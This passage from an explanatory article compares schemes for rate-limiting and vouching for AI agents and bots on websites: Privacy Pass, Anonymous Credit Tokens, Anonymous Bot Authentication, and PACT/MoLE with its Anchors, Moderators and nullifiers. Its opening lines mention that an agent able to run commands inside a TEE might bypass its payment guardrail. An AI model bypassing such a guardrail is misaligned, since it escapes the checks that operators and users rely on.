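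The rule works only if every payment has to pass through it. Jin and colleagues warn that a private agent that can run commands inside the TEE might bypass its guardrail, and suggest letting the operator add only prompts, not code. They also expect most users to rely on the research community to decide which guardrails are good enough. A small hotel would have to rely on it too, or let its filtering company choose.

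## Anonymous credentials vouched for by several issuers

Most schemes for agents so far require an agent to reveal its operator or its software. A hotel that only wants to stop floods of requests doesn't need to know either. In April 2026, however, Cloudflare argued that a system for governing access to websites can have only two of three properties: decentralisation, anonymity and accountability.

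| Properties | Cloudflare's example | The drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised and anonymous | The web by default | A blocked visitor can come straight back under a new identity |
| Decentralised and accountable | "Log in with" buttons | Visitors need an account, and a third party learns where they use it |
| Anonymous and accountable | Nothing in wide use, though the web PKI comes closest | Somebody has to write and enforce rules |

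The web PKI is a good precedent for rules on issuers but not for anonymity. Root programs can remove a CA that keeps failing, and public logs help outsiders notice the failures. But every website certificate names a domain, and the logs publish that name.

Taken literally, the claim would also rule out what Cloudflare wants. In the same article, Cloudflare calls decentralisation "mandatory" on the open web and hopes for a system that is open, private and accountable.

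The claim does hold if nobody vouches for anyone. When visitors can create new identities without limit, blocking an anonymous identity achieves nothing, so somebody has to make them scarce. But many organisations could do this, with each site choosing which to accept. These organisations could be publicly known even if the visitors they vouch for are anonymous. A site can hold a visitor to account by cutting off access, without learning a name. The three properties therefore conflict, but a system can have a fair amount of each.

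### Tokens that the issuer can't recognise

Privacy Pass, the protocol behind Apple's Private Access Tokens, began in 2018 as a way to spare users of the anonymous Tor network some of Cloudflare's CAPTCHAs. A visitor passes a check once, receives tokens from an issuer, and later redeems them at websites. The issuer can't connect a redeemed token with the visitor who received it, even if the website helps.

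One version uses a blind signature. The issuer has a public key (N and e) and a private key d, and all the calculations keep only the remainder after division by N. In simplified form:

1. The browser picks a random token t and a random number r, and sends the issuer H(t) × r^e.
2. The issuer signs this with its private key, which gives H(t)^d × r.
3. The browser divides by r and keeps H(t)^d, a valid signature on t.
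4. The website receives t and the signature, and checks that (H(t)^d)^e = H(t).

The issuer only ever saw H(t) hidden behind r, so it can't recognise t when the website receives it.

Cloudflare handles billions of Privacy Pass tokens a day, mostly for privacy relays, which hide users' IP addresses. Mozilla points out that Privacy Pass has worked best where a few parties agreed in advance on who issues tokens and who accepts them.

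It works less well among strangers. If the hotel sees that a particular newspaper's website issued a token, it learns that the visitor has probably been to that site. The hotel also can't cancel tokens one visitor at a time. If an issuer gives a bot 100 tokens and the bot misbehaves while using the first, the other 99 still work.

Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT), a newer design, deal with the second problem by putting a hidden balance in a credential. Suppose the hotel gives each visitor a balance of 20, and deducts 1 for viewing a page and 10 for holding a room. To hold a room, the visitor's software proves that the balance is at least 10, and the hotel returns a new credential with the balance reduced by 10. The hotel never learns the balance. A bot trying to hold forty rooms would run out of credit after two. The hotel can also cut off a visitor by refusing to return a credential, as *Privacy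 Pass Issuance Protocol for ACT* (2026) explains.

### Anonymous Bot Authentication

EFF objects to Web Bot Auth because sites that can identify each bot can also block competitors, dissidents or anyone who hasn't paid. Archivists and researchers could lose access along with abusive scrapers. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that would let a site recognise an acceptable bot without learning which one it is. Rescorla had earlier criticised both Web Environment Integrity and the first Web Bot Auth drafts.

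The system has two kinds of trusted party. An Anchor decides which bots to vouch for. A Moderator enforces a site's limits, and could be the hotel itself or its filtering company. For the travel agent, it would work like this:

1. agent.example registers with an Anchor, which checks that it meets a published policy, such as being a registered company or holding a domain name.
2. The Anchor signs an Endorsement, which the agent can use at any number of sites.
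3. On its first visit to the hotel, the agent sends the Moderator a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the agent has a valid Endorsement without revealing the Endorsement itself.
4. The Moderator issues a credential with a usage limit.
5. The agent presents that credential with its later requests.

A bot could try to get around its limit by repeating step 3 to collect more credentials. The proof therefore includes a number called a nullifier. In simplified form:

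nullifier = H(secret in the Endorsement, Moderator's domain, time window)

A second attempt in the same window produces the same nullifier, so the Moderator refuses it. As with the pseudonyms in Direct Anonymous Attestation, the airline's Moderator can't match its nullifier with the hotel's. The agent could send a full zero-knowledge proof with every request instead, but these proofs take far more computing power and bandwidth than the credential does.

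Rescorla and Barnes compare Anchors with CAs because many websites could rely on a few Anchors. One Anchor might verify that a company exists, and another might simply charge $100. Each site would choose which policies to accept, or several Anchors could follow common rules, as CAs do.

The number of Anchors matters because a bot has to register with enough of them to satisfy all the sites it visits. Rescorla and Barnes think the worst outcome would be for sites to routinely request Anchors that bots haven't registered with. A small hotel could not insist on its own Anchor, because most bots wouldn't bother to register with it. But they think a large network that serves many sites could, so a company like Cloudflare might become an important Anchor as well as a Moderator.

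### What a site gives up

Rescorla and Barnes accept that anonymity rules out some ways of controlling bots. A site can't allow or block a particular bot, or audit what it has done. The site also has a harder time noticing patterns, such as a bot trying stolen passwords on many accounts.

Suppose agent.example keeps holding rooms it never pays for. The hotel can stop renewing the agent's credential, but when the next time window starts, the agent can use its Endorsement to get a new one. Only the Anchor can exclude the agent permanently, and the hotel can't tell the Anchor which client it is. With Web Bot Auth, the hotel could block agent.example by name.

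Two bots can also share their allowances. If one visits only hotels and the other only airlines, each can use the other's unused Endorsement to double its limit. The hotel can still use IP addresses and behaviour to look for abuse.

The system is therefore best suited to sites that need to limit the amount of traffic. A news archive could let every endorsed crawler fetch 1,000 pages a day without identifying individual crawlers. The hotel would probably still ask for a login or a deposit before holding a room.

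### PACT, and how an agent would use it

Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) apply similar ideas to people's browsers. Dennis Jackson of Mozilla wrote the original proposal, and Trouton (2025), of Google, put it on the agenda of a web standards group that works on fraud that December. Cloudflare hosted a workshop on PACT in London in May 2026. Schlesinger (2026) reports that participants mainly wanted to spare people repeated checks on different sites, and that they thought PACT also covered AI agents in browsers.

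Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Shopify announced the project in June 2026. According to The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*, Shopify is interested because each unnecessary challenge can make a shopper abandon a purchase. The underlying design is called Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE), and Rescorla and Barnes borrow its terms and protocols for bots.

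In PACT, an Anchor could be any website that has something scarce to vouch for, such as a paid subscription or an old account. Mozilla's *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era* uses the example of a VPN, a service that hides its customers' IP addresses. Many sites block VPNs because abusive and honest customers share the same addresses. If the VPN vouched for each subscriber, the hotel could limit each subscriber separately.

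The honeymoon couple's browser would collect an Endorsement from their VPN and exchange it for a Credential when they first visited the hotel's site. Each site would have only one Moderator, so that the set of Moderators a browser had dealt with could not be used to fingerprint it. Several sites could share a Moderator, and good behaviour at one would then improve the couple's access to the others.

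Mozilla describes two ways for an agent to take part:

| | The agent uses its user's Credential | The operator runs an Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Who vouches | A service the user already deals with | The company behind the agent |
| Who loses access after abuse | The user | The agent, and possibly every agent the operator vouches for |
| Can a site treat agents differently? | Not from the Credential alone | Yes, if it keeps agents' Anchors separate from people's |

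The first way suits an agent that runs in the couple's own browser. If the agent floods the hotel with requests, the couple lose their standing with the hotel, so they have a reason to choose a better agent. The first way suits a hosted agent less well, because agent.example would have to hold thousands of customers' Credentials on its servers and could misuse them. agent.example could avoid this by running its own Anchor, but then the hotel would have to decide whether to trust an operator to vouch for its own agents.

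The hotel would not learn in either case whether the couple had approved the booking. A thief with one stolen card and an ordinary VPN subscription would also pass, because one booking is well within any sensible limit.

### Hidden Anchors and the weakest one

If a browser revealed its Anchor, it would also reveal something about its user, such as a subscription to a particular service, so PACT hides the Anchor. The Moderator publishes a list of the Anchors it accepts, and the browser proves that its Endorsement came from one of them without revealing which one. The list must contain at least two Anchors for this to hide anything.

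The drawback is that the Moderator has to give every new visitor the same initial access. Suppose the hotel accepts Endorsements from a bank, a VPN and a free email service. The hotel might want to give the bank's customers 1,000 requests a day and the email users ten, but it can't tell the two groups apart. An attacker will get Endorsements from the email service because they are cheapest. Mozilla concludes that initial access has to match the weakest Anchor, and that the Moderator can raise it later for visitors who behave well.

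This resembles the problem of the weakest CA, but it does less damage, because a careless Anchor affects only the Moderators that have chosen to accept it.

Each Anchor also has to limit how many Endorsements it gives a person. Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026), in *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, give a simple bound:

total abuse = requests before the Moderator cuts off a Credential × number of Endorsements

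If the Moderator notices abuse after 50 requests per Endorsement, an attacker with four Endorsements gets 200 requests. An attacker who steals an Anchor's signing key can create unlimited Endorsements, and so send unlimited abusive requests, until Moderators drop that Anchor.

Rescorla and Barnes treat hiding the Anchor as optional. This makes sense for bots, because a crawler has less privacy to lose than a person, and a Moderator that can see the Anchor can give high-volume bots a higher limit.

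### Finding a bad Anchor without identifying visitors

Suppose a Moderator accepts ten Anchors and 3% of visits are abusive. All ten Anchors might be slightly careless, or one might be selling Endorsements to anyone. If the Moderator can't find out which, it will probably accept only large, familiar Anchors, and new ones will have no way to prove themselves.

Mozilla proposes to measure this with Prio, a system for adding up private data. The details for PACT don't exist yet, but the basic method could work like this:

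1. The browser writes a 1 for the Anchor it used and a 0 for each of the other nine.
2. It splits each number into two random-looking shares. Counting only remainders after division by 101, a 1 could become 37 and 65, and a 0 could become 80 and 21. A real system would use a much larger number than 101.
3. It sends one set of shares to each of two servers, run by different organisations.
4. Each server adds up the shares from thousands of visits and reveals only its totals.
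5. Combining the two totals gives the number of visits for each Anchor.

Counting abusive visits separately would give an abuse rate for each Anchor. If one Anchor accounted for 5% of visits and 80% of the abuse, the Moderator could drop that Anchor without learning which visitors the Anchor had vouched for.

The two servers could identify a visitor's Anchor if they pooled their shares. A bot could also blame an innocent Anchor by putting the 1 in the wrong place, unless the protocol ties the shares to the real Endorsement. The MoLE draft doesn't solve this yet, and its section on feedback about Anchors contains only a "TODO" note.

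Scores would also give outsiders less to examine than Certificate Transparency does. Anyone can point to a bad certificate in a log, but a poor score shows only that an Anchor's visitors behave worse than average.

### What it would cost to flood a site

One can use Rescorla and Barnes's example of a $100 fee to estimate how well such a system might deter a scraper. Suppose each $100 registration yields one credential per site, and each site allows 1,000 requests a day per credential. A scraper would then need 1,000 credentials, costing $100,000, to send the hotel a million requests a day.

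The scraper can then use the same registrations at other sites, unless the sites share a Moderator and a single limit:

| Daily requests | Who applies the limit | Registrations needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million to one site | That site | 1,000 | $100,000 |
| A million to each of 100 sites | Each site separately | 1,000 | $100,000 |
| A million to each of 100 sites | One Moderator for all 100 | 100,000 | $10 million |

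If a registration lasts a year, the scraper in the first row pays about 0.03 cents per request. This would stop a casual scraper, but a well-funded AI company could easily afford it. The price also depends on the cheapest Anchor the hotel accepts. If the hotel also accepted an Anchor that vouched for any email account, and accounts cost ten cents each, the cost would fall from $100,000 to $100.

A shared Moderator makes this attack a hundred times more expensive, so sites have a good reason to choose a Moderator that many other sites already use. But a shared limit also restricts an honest travel agent that compares prices at a hundred hotels. A guest who books once a year with her own script might pay as much for a single $100 registration as for the room.

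### Whether a few companies will do all the vouching

Critics of PACT fear that it will replace one small group of trusted companies with another. Google and Microsoft already have accounts for a huge number of people, and Cloudflare already filters a large part of the web. If most sites accepted only these companies' Endorsements, anyone without an account would be worse off. Tokens could become practically compulsory without any agreement between sites, if each site gradually became more suspicious of visitors without them. Cloudflare acknowledges that infrastructure built to let people prove something can later be used to require that proof.

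Mozilla answers that any website could become an Anchor, each Moderator would choose its own Anchors, and each site would choose its own Moderator, all without a dominant company's permission. It concedes that the design can't reverse the existing concentration among companies that protect sites from abuse. Schlesinger and colleagues add that Moderators benefit from scale, because a large one sees more of each visitor's behaviour.

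Browser makers would have some control too. Schlesinger and colleagues say they could protect privacy by stopping their browsers from using an Anchor's Endorsements until enough people held them. This is sensible, since an Endorsement held by only five people reveals a lot about them. But a new Anchor would then have to attract users before its Endorsements were of any use, and the makers of Chrome, Edge and Firefox all back PACT.

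For people with no suitable Endorsement, Mozilla suggests that sites could fall back on CAPTCHAs, new accounts or existing logins, which would leave nobody worse off than today. This is the weaker answer, because Mozilla also says that bots now solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people do. A site that agreed would have little reason to keep offering CAPTCHAs, and PACT doesn't require it to.

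Still, PACT would be easier for small operators to use than the lists that Cloudflare and Visa run. The guest with her own script has no company to register, but she may well have a VPN subscription or a ten-year-old email account. If her script controlled her ordinary browser, it could use the Credentials she already had. An archive's crawler or a researcher measuring the web has no such account and would need an Anchor willing to vouch for bots.

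### Where the work stands

PACT was not in use at the end of July 2026, as Manic (2026) reported in *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet*. Its backers had promised to submit it for standardisation but had not given a launch date.

In July, engineers from Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare published drafts on MoLE's architecture, its cryptographic protocols and how to carry them in web requests. *MoLE HTTP Transport* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) covers the last of these. All are individual drafts, and the IETF labelled its MoLE mailing list "non-working group", so the project had less formal standing than Web Bot Auth, which has a working group.

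The designs are also immature. Rescorla and Barnes warn that their design has had little security analysis. They noticed that the nullifier in MoLE appeared to leave out the Moderator's identity, an omission that might stop a bot from using one Endorsement at several sites.

Another difficulty is that someone could record today's exchanges and later use a quantum computer to work out who was behind them. Schlesinger and colleagues therefore want the privacy protections to resist quantum attacks from the start. Protection against forged credentials is less urgent, because a forger would need a quantum computer at the time of the attack. Cloudflare's *The post-quantum future of web privacy* (November 2026) examines the quantum threat to privacy protocols of this kind.
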